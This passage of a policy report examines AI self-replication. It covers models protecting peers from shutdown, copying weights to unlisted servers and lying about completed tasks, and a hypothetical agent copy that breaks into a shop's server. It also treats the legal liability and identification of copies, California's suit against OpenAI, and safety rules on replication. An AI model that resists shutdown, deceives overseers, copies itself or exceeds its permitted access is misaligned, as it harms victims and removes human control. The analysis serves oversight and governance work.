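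The exact rates are doubtful. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that the behaviour exists and is stronger toward friendly peers, but did not confirm how common it is. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but its results for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it retested Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had updated the model.

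It is also unclear whether this is loyalty among AI systems. In the replication, four models protected a human employee about to lose their job roughly as much as they protected an AI peer. That makes a special bond between AI systems less likely, and suggests that the models may have applied a general rule against harming others too broadly. The models may also have been role-playing, since the scenarios drew their attention to the working relationship. Google DeepMind had found that self-preservation in earlier tests almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. But Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

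Models don't always treat each other kindly, either. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) put a model in charge of a subordinate that refused to do a task. All the models in the original test except Anthropic's threatened the subordinate, and Grok and Gemini also lied that the task was complete. How a model treats another therefore seems to depend heavily on the roles it is given.

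Whatever causes an agent to move another model's weights to an unlisted server, the developer loses control of the shutdown. A developer should therefore leave the final step of a shutdown to a person or an ordinary program, and check any AI system's account of which agents have stopped.

### Preparing before an emergency

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers record who makes each decision and hold regular exercises. A full rehearsal would interrupt service to customers, but a developer could practise on one data centre at a time and count the agents still running afterwards. If a shutdown order reaches 99.5% of 20,000 agents, 100 are still active, and it is better to find out why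 before an emergency. The exercise should include deciding whether to shut down, since a faster shutdown mechanism would not have prevented OpenAI's mistake in June of letting the test continue.

Credentials that expire by themselves cut off an agent's access even if no stop order gets through. With a one-hour limit, an agent whose credentials aren't renewed loses access within the hour. But 20,000 agents would need 480,000 renewals a day, and if the renewal system failed, all of them would soon lose access. Reid and colleagues add that short-lived credentials are poorly suited to long-running agents. Expiring credentials also don't stop a copy that has its own weights from running, though they limit what it can reach. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on spending and on the number of agents, which could contain permitted copying before it becomes unmanageable.

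Cloud companies could check who is renting powerful machines and freeze suspicious accounts. Identity checks hindered the AI systems of 2025, but a human accomplice could still pass them, and an AI copying itself needs only one careless provider. It could also avoid the checks altogether by hijacking machines. The checks would probably help most by keeping a rogue population off the best hardware, which would limit the harm it could do more than it would limit the number of copies.

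Agreeing on emergency contacts takes little effort by comparison. A developer that finds its weights on a stranger's server at night needs to know whom to call at the cloud company, and the person who answers needs the authority to act. In the growth model, each day saved at this stage shortens the clean-up by about four days. Reid and colleagues compare the missing mechanism to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, except that an AI version would have to work across many companies at once. No standards body has brought those companies together to build one, and it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it halted a shared service over a false alarm.

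## Identifying a copy and assigning responsibility for what it does

After people shut down a copy that caused damage, someone still has to pay for it. Working out who should pay is fairly simple if one company ran the copy on its own machines, but much harder when copies start other copies, because each new copy adds a step between the damage and any decision a person made.

### A price search that goes wrong

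Suppose a furniture shop owner wants to know what competitors charge. The owner subscribes to a shopping assistant that one company, the deployer, has built on another company's open-weight model. The owner gives the assistant a list of products and $500 to spend, and the assistant starts 200 sub-agents. One of them rents ten machines from a cloud company to speed up its share of the work and installs a copy of the model on each.

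One of these copies later starts another and changes the instructions from reading public price lists to getting the prices by any method that works. The new copy breaks into a lighting shop's server and corrupts its order records. Repairs cost $80,000.

Permission and records both get weaker from sub-agents to rented machines to break-ins. The owner agreed to sub-agents and may have agreed to rented machines by handing over a budget, but nobody agreed to a break-in.

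| Party | Its part in the damage | What its records show | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model and published the weights | Nothing about this job | It could not control what others did with the model |
| Deployer | Built the harness and let sub-agents spend money | The 200 sub-agents and a payment to a cloud company | It told no agent to break in anywhere |
| User | Asked for prices and set the budget | A request and a bill | The owner did not know the ten machines existed |
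| Cloud company | Rented out the machines | An account and a payment in the user's name | It does not inspect what its customers run |

The lighting shop has only the attacking machine's network address. That address leads to the cloud company and then to the furniture shop, whose owner knew less about the copies than the deployer did.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib from the Institute for Law and AI, tells a similar story. A user lets an assistant speed up a home internet connection. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The job involved 17 copies of one model and several models from other companies. Some of these no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. A court would have to determine which AI did it.

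Arbel and colleagues divide the identification of AI systems into two problems. Thin identity links each action of an AI system to the person or company the system acts for. Banks do something similar when they verify their customers' identities. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents as lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

They think thin identity is not enough because people can't foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a short version of the argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compares the agent to a Walmart employee who goes rogue. The law holds the employee liable because the employee knows the plan and can prevent the harm by not carrying it out. A penalty that set back an AI agent's goals could influence the agent in the same way, whether or not it is conscious.

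Whom a penalty must fall on to deter misconduct depends on the copies' goals. In Arbel and colleagues' example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are happy whenever either succeeds, Anna will confess to everything so that Betty can carry on, and only punishing both will deter them. Copies of a model could be like the twins in either case.

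Simply counting copies doesn't settle which pair they resemble. The price search involved one set of weights and 212 instances:

1 + 200 + 10 + 1 = 212

Counting agents by their goals might give two, because the last copy had different instructions, or one, because all the copies aimed for the same prices. The essay *The Pando Problem* raised the same difficulty, but a court has to choose an answer to impose a penalty.

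Copying makes it hard to identify an agent and assign responsibility for its actions, because some copies, such as forks, inherit far more of the original than others. If an agent splits and each part takes some of its memories, neither is clearly the original. When agents merge their notes into one memory, a plan can remain after the agent that made it is gone. An agent can also change gradually, through new weights, instructions and memories, until nothing of the original remains. Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, and two agents may behave alike for different reasons.

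### A company run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the counting problem with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. People listed in a public registry would own it, but AI systems would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts and be sued. The owner would give a secret digital key to a managing AI, which could then grant limited powers to other AIs. Any action taken with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's own, even if a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions.

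The registry would solve the thin problem. For the thick problem, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. An agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve anything. If the A-corp holds those resources and pays for any damage, its managing AI has reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals.

Suppose one copy is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy might let the Copenhagen copy look up taxi prices but not buy tickets. An A-corp that trusted the wrong copies would waste its money and close, so the surviving A-corps would each tend to act like a single agent with consistent goals. Arbel and colleagues call A-corps "markets for personal identity".

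One objection is that A-corps would protect the people behind them from liability. The Institute for Family Studies, in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, warns that legal personhood for AI could insulate AI companies in this way. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they put in. If the shopping assistant had been an A-corp with $500, the lighting shop could have recovered less than 1% of its loss. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and that negligent owners or developers would remain liable. Requiring a minimum level of insurance would address the objection better, because the lighting shop would not need a second lawsuit.

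Penalties are also unlikely to deter short-lived copies. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets volunteered for risky experiments. A copy that will end within the hour has nothing to lose from a judgment next year, so deterrence depends on a managing AI that lasts longer and has long-term goals. Even that manager may have little at stake, since Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the human owner could take out all the money and close the company.

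Arbel and colleagues expect an escaped copy to struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer registered customers with whom they can make enforceable contracts. This argument from resources is weakest for copies that hijack machines, as the experimental worms did, because they don't need to buy computing power.

Other critics think a new kind of company is unnecessary. *The Phantom Agent* argues that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people under existing doctrines, because they already infer intent from behaviour and circumstances. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design a complete framework in advance and that courts should update, step by step, agency law (the law on people who act for others).

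Politicians also disagree about legal personhood for AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) notes that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "non-human corporations".

The case for thin identity is much stronger than the case for A-corps. A registry that links agents to people would be useful even if no AI system ever ran a company. Thick identity matters more if agents start working for months at a time with little supervision, and the incentives that are supposed to produce it are untested.

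### How an identifier would work

An identifier for agents would use digital signatures. The holder signs a message with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Browsers already use this method to check that a website is genuine.

In the price search, an authority would first check who the deployer is and publish its public key. The deployer would then issue the assistant a certificate stating whom it works for, what it may do and when its authority ends. The assistant would sign a narrower certificate for each sub-agent, naming itself as the parent. One sub-agent might be allowed to read websites, and another to spend up to $100. Anyone who received a signed request could follow the certificates from child to parent, back to the deployer and the furniture shop.

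As with other credentials, revoking a sub-agent's certificate would also cancel any certificates derived from it, but a check is most useful earlier, when the sub-agent tries to rent machines. If the cloud company had asked for a certificate, it would have seen that this sub-agent had no authority to rent them, and the later copies would not have existed.

A signature proves only that the signer had the key. The copy that broke into the lighting shop could have signed with its parent's key, and the signature would still have been valid even though the copy's instructions had changed. A certificate could include a short code calculated from the agent's instructions, so that any change would show. But on a rented machine, the copy may control the software that reports this code.

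Identifiers also depend on cooperation because they are part of the software around a model, not its weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out, and someone who stole a model would certainly do so. Businesses can refuse to deal with unidentified agents, which gives honest operators a reason to register, but refusing doesn't stop a copy from breaking in, as one did at the lighting shop. Arbel and colleagues add that some agents will present false credentials and some businesses will prefer not to know whom they are dealing with.

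They therefore want laws that require agents to register and businesses to check them. People acting for themselves would need no new credentials, which is sensible, but an unregistered agent could then pose as a person. Identifiers would help most with accidents among companies that all keep proper records. They would help much less against a stolen copy, although its lack of a valid certificate would at least be a reason for suspicion.

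### Standards so far

The main American effort is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked for comments on a possible project. Its questions included whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to link its actions to a person's approval. They plan to adapt existing standards, including OAuth, which lets a program use an account within set limits, and SCIM, which creates and removes identities across several systems.

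The project covers agents inside businesses, where the owner has the most control. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the project would not cover the copy that attacked the lighting shop.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses and has since published two blog posts on the subject, most recently *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, October 2026). However, the programme for a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the demonstration project as planned.

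Related work on access tokens, the temporary credentials that many programs use, is further along. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, have issued final recommendations to US government agencies and their cloud providers for issuing, checking and revoking these tokens.

Srinivasan (2026) describes several efforts outside government. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording an agent's actions, and a group at the web standards body W3C is working on agent identity. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's A2A already define how agents communicate with tools and with each other across companies. Most of the technical pieces for tracing a cooperative agent therefore exist, but no general system connects them to a responsible person.

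### Existing law and the price search

O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI system could break the law. The lighting shop would have to sue a person or a company. The details vary by country, and courts have little experience with such cases, but three familiar doctrines give some idea of the result.

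Under negligence, the shop has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable damage. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 comparing the cost of a precaution with the damage it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the deployer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that costs a stranger $80,000:

1,000 × 0.001 × $80,000 = $80,000 a year

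If the deployer could prevent most of these accidents for $10,000 a year by stopping sub-agents from renting machines, it looks negligent for not doing so. For a single customer, the expected damage is only $80 a year, far less than the cost of supervising 200 sub-agents. The furniture shop's owner was therefore probably not negligent, unless they ignored a warning.

The developer's liability is harder to judge, but its position would be weak if it knew that the model broke into systems to finish routine jobs. The cloud company would probably be liable only if it learned of the attack and did nothing. After the incidents of 2026, all four would find it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable.

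Under product liability law, a maker can be liable for damage caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless. It can often defend itself by showing that someone altered the product after the sale. Here a copy altered the instructions itself, and the lighting shop could argue that its tendency to do so was the defect. But American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and they often exclude purely financial losses from this kind of claim.

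A European Union directive adopted in 2024 counts software as a product, but it compensates only individuals, so it would not help a company that lost its order records. It also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An American court may soon have to consider whether software is a product, because Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June for strict liability and negligence, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

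The rule that a principal is responsible for its agent seems to fit best, but "agent" here traditionally means a person. If courts extended the rule to AI systems, they would ask whether the copy was still doing its job. An employer can be liable for an employee who uses forbidden methods to do assigned work, but usually not for one who pursues a private purpose. The copy broke in to get prices, and getting prices was its job, so a court could hold its principal liable even if the principal had taken reasonable care.

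The lighting shop would still have to show who the principal was. The deployer resembles a contractor hired by the furniture shop, and clients are usually not liable for a contractor's wrongs. The deployer is therefore the main candidate for liability under both this doctrine and negligence, since it chose the harness and could have limited the copying most easily. If a thief had launched the first agent, the main candidate would be the thief, whom the lighting shop might never find.

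### When each copy does only a little

Suppose instead that the lighting shop's server can handle 10,000 requests a minute. One morning, 240 copies belonging to 240 different users each send it 50:

240 × 50 = 12,000

The server fails, and the shop loses $24,000. Courts normally ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's action. Had any one copy been absent, the server would still have received 11,950 requests and failed, so each user can say that their copy made no difference. An equal share of the loss would be only $100, less than the cost of suing. If one user had started all 240 copies, that user would be liable for the full loss.

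Courts have some ways to assign liability when no one can tell who caused a harm. They can hold people who acted together jointly liable, but barriers between copies make joint action hard to show, and copies with the same habits may visit the same site at the same time without any agreement. Courts can also divide the loss by rough shares. In 1980, California's highest court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES recover damages from its makers according to each maker's market share, because the women could not tell whose pills had caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian court that ordered both of two identical twins to pay child support after a DNA test could not show which one was the father.

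Shared liability compensates the victim, but under it a careful user can have to pay as much as a careless one. It may make more sense to hold the deployer or developer responsible, since either could limit how many copies visit one site at once. A government can also sue to end a danger to the public without tracing every loss to a particular agent.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California took this approach to the Hugging Face incident when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Because OpenAI launched the agents itself, the state can easily tie them to a company and does not need to show which copy did what. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

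California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper supervision, missed or ignored warning signs, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

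The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

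Counting matters here too, although the court would count violations, not agents. If it found one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be modest:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders and the surrender of profits may matter more than the penalties.

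OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The state's complaint about the subpoenas contradicts the claim of transparency, and a court may have to decide which account is right.

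The case is still at an early stage. The News International reported in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) that Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November. No ruling on the allegations had emerged by then.

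## Rules on self-replication and on running many copies

California sued OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The rules that apply before any harm occurs are mostly company safety policies, along with a few laws and codes. Nearly all of them require a developer to assess what one model can do, but few cover how many copies will run or what those copies could do together.

### Replication in company safety policies

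Several AI companies have promised to add specific protections before going further if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. Anthropic (2023) made an early commitment of this kind, aimed at preventing catastrophes such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths. One of its original triggers was autonomous replication. A model that reached this threshold would need ASL-3 protections, a stricter level of security and safeguards against misuse.

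In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that reached the checkpoint would undergo more tests, and Anthropic aimed to have stronger security for the weights ready, or nearly ready, by then. The policy mentions replication only in passing, as an example of another ability that may deserve attention.

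Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and later concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it had already replaced the autonomy tests named in the old policy with others, although one reading of that policy required an update first.

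According to Air and colleagues, the 2026 rewrite then dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. None of the four thresholds in the version in force since 8 July 2026 concerns replication. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and one covers automated research. In the same rewrite, Anthropic stopped tying future abilities to fixed lists of protections, which it found too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because a company that paused alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

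A self-copying system could still be covered by the sabotage threshold if it worked inside an AI company and tampered with the training of its successors. A small model that spread across television boxes would not be covered, because nobody would rely on it and it would have no access to anything sensitive.

The research threshold comes closer to a rule about running many copies. Anthropic's models would meet it if, for example, they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which would take many instances. The company's regular risk reports must also cover any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Scale matters in both rules, but neither sets a number of copies or requires a test of how they behave together.

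OpenAI used to track replication as part of a category called model autonomy, which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split into three. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, so a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate security, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not make a condition of any release. The only response the framework lists for replication is to turn it back into a tracked category.

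OpenAI's reason was that the threat was not yet well enough understood. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi called OpenAI's reason "very clearly not true" and pointed to RepliBench, which UK AISI had published that same week. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more favourable and welcomed the research categories.

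The tests of 2026 have strengthened thezvi's case on measurement, since researchers can now score replication from start to finish. OpenAI still has a point about severity, because it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and nobody has shown how a population of medium-sized models would cause that much. But a rule that requires proof of severity may come too late if the harm is hard to reverse, and irreversibility is one of OpenAI's own criteria.

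OpenAI's replication and hacking categories might also miss a model that can break into only weak machines and copy itself there, as Qwen3.6-27B did. The replication category covers only systems that do severe harm without using abilities from a tracked category, and hacking is a tracked ability. But the "High" level for hacking requires attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the automated discovery of serious flaws.

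After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework to better reflect the environments in which models operate. Meanwhile, the company continued to apply the framework to single models. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Replication was not a factor in that decision, which brought in stricter protections.

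One of OpenAI's newer rules applies to every copy on its own machines. Whenever Astra uses tools, a monitoring system has to check the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the runs it checks, so monitoring 20,000 instances would take about as much as running 4,000 more. The computing power needed for monitoring grows with the number of copies, while a test before release takes the same amount however many copies follow.

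Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a capability level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that level and added levels for models that might use their reasoning to get around human control.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has kept replication as a separate risk. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) test whether models set up working replicas on other machines, and add a scenario in which the system is repeatedly threatened with termination. The laboratory's wider list of risks also includes collusion between agents, but the 2026 update has no new tests of it. The laboratory's research programme assesses other companies' models, so it cannot hold back a release.

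### Public rules and statements

In March 2024, a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on several non-binding red lines, the first of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". The 2025 self-replication paper quotes this statement.

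The wording forbids the ability to copy, whether or not a system ever uses it, and requires human help as well as consent. In Palisade's chain experiment, people approved the copying but gave no help after the first prompt, so on a literal reading at least one model that anyone can download has already crossed the line. Ministers also named replication without human approval in their statement from the Seoul summit two months later, which was also only a declaration.

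The European Union has gone furthest in turning such concerns into law. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models, and an explanatory passage in the Act mentions models that copy themselves as a risk to consider. The July 2025 code of practice, which describes how developers can meet these duties, lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control and collusion with other AI systems as a tendency to examine. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still meet the duties in the Act. The European Commission can fine a company that fails to meet them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

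California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not mention copying, but the framework must cover catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

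The words "single incident" could matter a great deal for separated copies. Suppose 1,000 copies each steal $2 million from a different company:

1,000 × $2,000,000 = $2 billion

The thefts would do twice the damage needed to meet the threshold if they counted as one incident, but each would do only 0.2% of the damage needed if they counted as 1,000 incidents. Barriers between the copies would make it easier to argue that the thefts were separate incidents, because there might be no shared plan linking them.

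A company's best-known safety policy may not be the one it must follow by law. Anthropic handles California's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework for California and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It sorts loss of control into three tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. All three describe what "the model" can do. An example in the highest tier is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is close to replication. But OpenAI's list of causes of loss of control mentions self-improvement twice and never mentions self-replication. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which METR hosts on its website, mentions self-replication in wording very close to the EU code's.

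OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes an American federal law with rules on the most severe risks, including loss-of-control scenarios with catastrophic results. The Institute for Security and Technology's reply, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the proposal's main requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist, such as ways to measure loss of control. This objection is weaker for replication than for loss of control in general, because researchers can already test for replication.

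| Instrument | What it names | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Copying without human approval and assistance | Nobody |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Replication without human approval | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Self-replication, in an explanatory passage | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Self-replication and collusion | Companies that sign it, as a way to comply with the Act |
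| California's law | Evading control, but not copying | Developers of the largest models |
| OpenAI's federal proposal | Loss of control | Nobody, unless Congress passes a law |

### Six proposals compared

None of these instruments limits how many copies may run. Six kinds of rule could partly fill this gap, and some already exist in limited form.

| Proposal | What it requires | Who would enforce it | How someone could avoid it |
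|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A person agrees before an AI system copies itself | Developers, through the harness, with outside audits | Run an open-weight model without the check |
| Caps on instances | A limit for each customer or task | The company that runs the model | Open more accounts, or run fewer but faster copies |
| Registers of large deployments | Operators report the size, purpose and a contact person | A government agency | Split the deployment into parts below the threshold |
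| Customer checks | Computing providers verify who rents powerful chips | Providers, under government supervision | Use a human accomplice or hijacked machines |
| Incident reports | Developers report unauthorised contact between agents | A government agency | Avoid looking for it, or treat it as a harmless fault |
| Group tests | Developers test many copies together before large-scale use | Developers and outside evaluators | Test only small groups |

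Human approval follows most directly from the Beijing statement, but whether it is practical depends on what a person has to approve. At ten seconds each, approving the 111,110 sub-agents in the extreme example of nested helpers would take a person about 309 hours, and the person would soon stop reading the requests. A user could instead approve a budget, such as 50 copies on one account until the evening, and ordinary sub-agents within that budget would need no further approval. An AI system would still need separate permission to install its weights on a new machine, because that step is the hardest to undo.

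A cap on instances is simple to state, but an operator could run a tenth as many copies at ten times the speed and get about as much done. A cap on total computing power would be harder to get around, but it would do less against problems that depend on the number of participants, such as the rule-breaking that Tan and colleagues found more often in their largest groups. An operator worried about both the total work done and the number of participants would need both limits. Either limit would work best on a company's own service, where the software can refuse to start another instance.

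The Beijing scientists also called for governments to register powerful models and large training runs. A register of deployments would go further, because the same model can run as ten copies or as tens of thousands. It would probably not have prevented the attack in July, since an entry for OpenAI's test would not have revealed the message board. But Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, and a register with emergency contacts would have given it a short list of companies to call. The register would need good protection, because attackers could use it to find where the largest groups of agents run.

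Governments have considered customer checks for other reasons. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers train very large models. To catch unpermitted copying, a rule would also have to cover domestic customers and much smaller jobs, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training a model. Checking every small rental would be expensive, so a sensible rule might apply only to machines with enough memory to run a capable model. That would leave out cheap devices, which a replicator would have to hijack rather than rent.

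Some rules already require developers to report AI incidents, but they are poorly suited to contact between agents. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, which explicitly includes a model taking its own weights out of the company. California requires a report within 15 days of a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Its definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in June had hurt nobody, and it would be hard to show that it met either test. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses so that events that hurt nobody are still reported. A similar system for AI would need a clear trigger, such as agents using a channel that their operator had not approved, or it would fill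 up with reports of trivial faults.

Group tests are the only one of the six proposals that would directly measure what copies do together. They are also expensive. Suppose a developer tests a model alone and in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000, and repeats each test 50 times:

50 × (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000) = 55,550 instances

Testing the model alone would take 50. The developer could save money by leaving out the largest groups, but a good result with 10 copies is weak evidence of how 1,000 would behave. ExploitGym also shows that such a test can be dangerous, since OpenAI meant its agents to work alone but they formed a group. The barriers around the whole group would need to be stronger than those used to test a single agent.

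### The case against special rules

A broad ban on copying without a person's approval would prohibit much routine computing work. Cloud software automatically starts more copies of a program when a website gets busy and removes them when traffic falls. Companies that work with AI also move large models between machines every day, so an inspector would have trouble telling forbidden copying from ordinary operations.

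This is a good reason to write the rule narrowly. An automatic scaling program follows limits a person set in advance, on machines that person controls. A rule could allow copying within such limits and forbid an AI system from raising them or using machines outside them. The agents that Zhang and colleagues put under heavy load would still be a hard case, because whether they broke the rule would depend on whether the owner had set a limit. Requiring owners to set one would settle most such cases with little burden.

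Critics can also point out that some models' weights are already public, including those of every model that copied itself in the tests by Air and colleagues. Developers cannot recall those models, whatever rules they are under, and a user can bypass an approval check in the harness by writing a different one.

This objection is largely right for models already released, where the useful rules are those on computing providers and on the security of ordinary machines. It is much weaker for future models. A government could require a company to test a new model for replication before publishing its weights. The test should be run with the safety training removed, since someone will remove it after release. OpenAI's framework already treats the release of weights as a reason for a new assessment, and it recommends fine-tuning a model during tests if the public will get the weights. But a testing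 rule would have to apply in every country with a leading developer of open-weight models, or the most capable replicators would come from the countries that lack the rule.

Caps could also hinder useful work. A hospital that analyses a million scans or a company that checks a large program for security faults may have good reasons to run thousands of copies. A fixed limit would slow them down, and it wouldn't make anyone safer if the copies have narrow tasks and little access. Limits based on access would do less damage, because a thousand copies that can only read scans need less supervision than ten that can rent servers. But compliance with access limits is harder to check than the number of copies, since a regulator would have to trust the operator's description or inspect the system.

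Existing law may not cover every dangerous case of self-replication. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, whether or not the intruder leaves a copy of itself. Some argue that this already covers the worst cases, and that companies that track hacking ability will notice most dangerous replicators anyway. But hacking laws need a person to punish, and an independent population of copies may have none. Some replicators also don't need to hack. One that rents its machines with honestly earned money might break no law until it causes harm, and under OpenAI's framework its ability to do this would still be only a subject for research.
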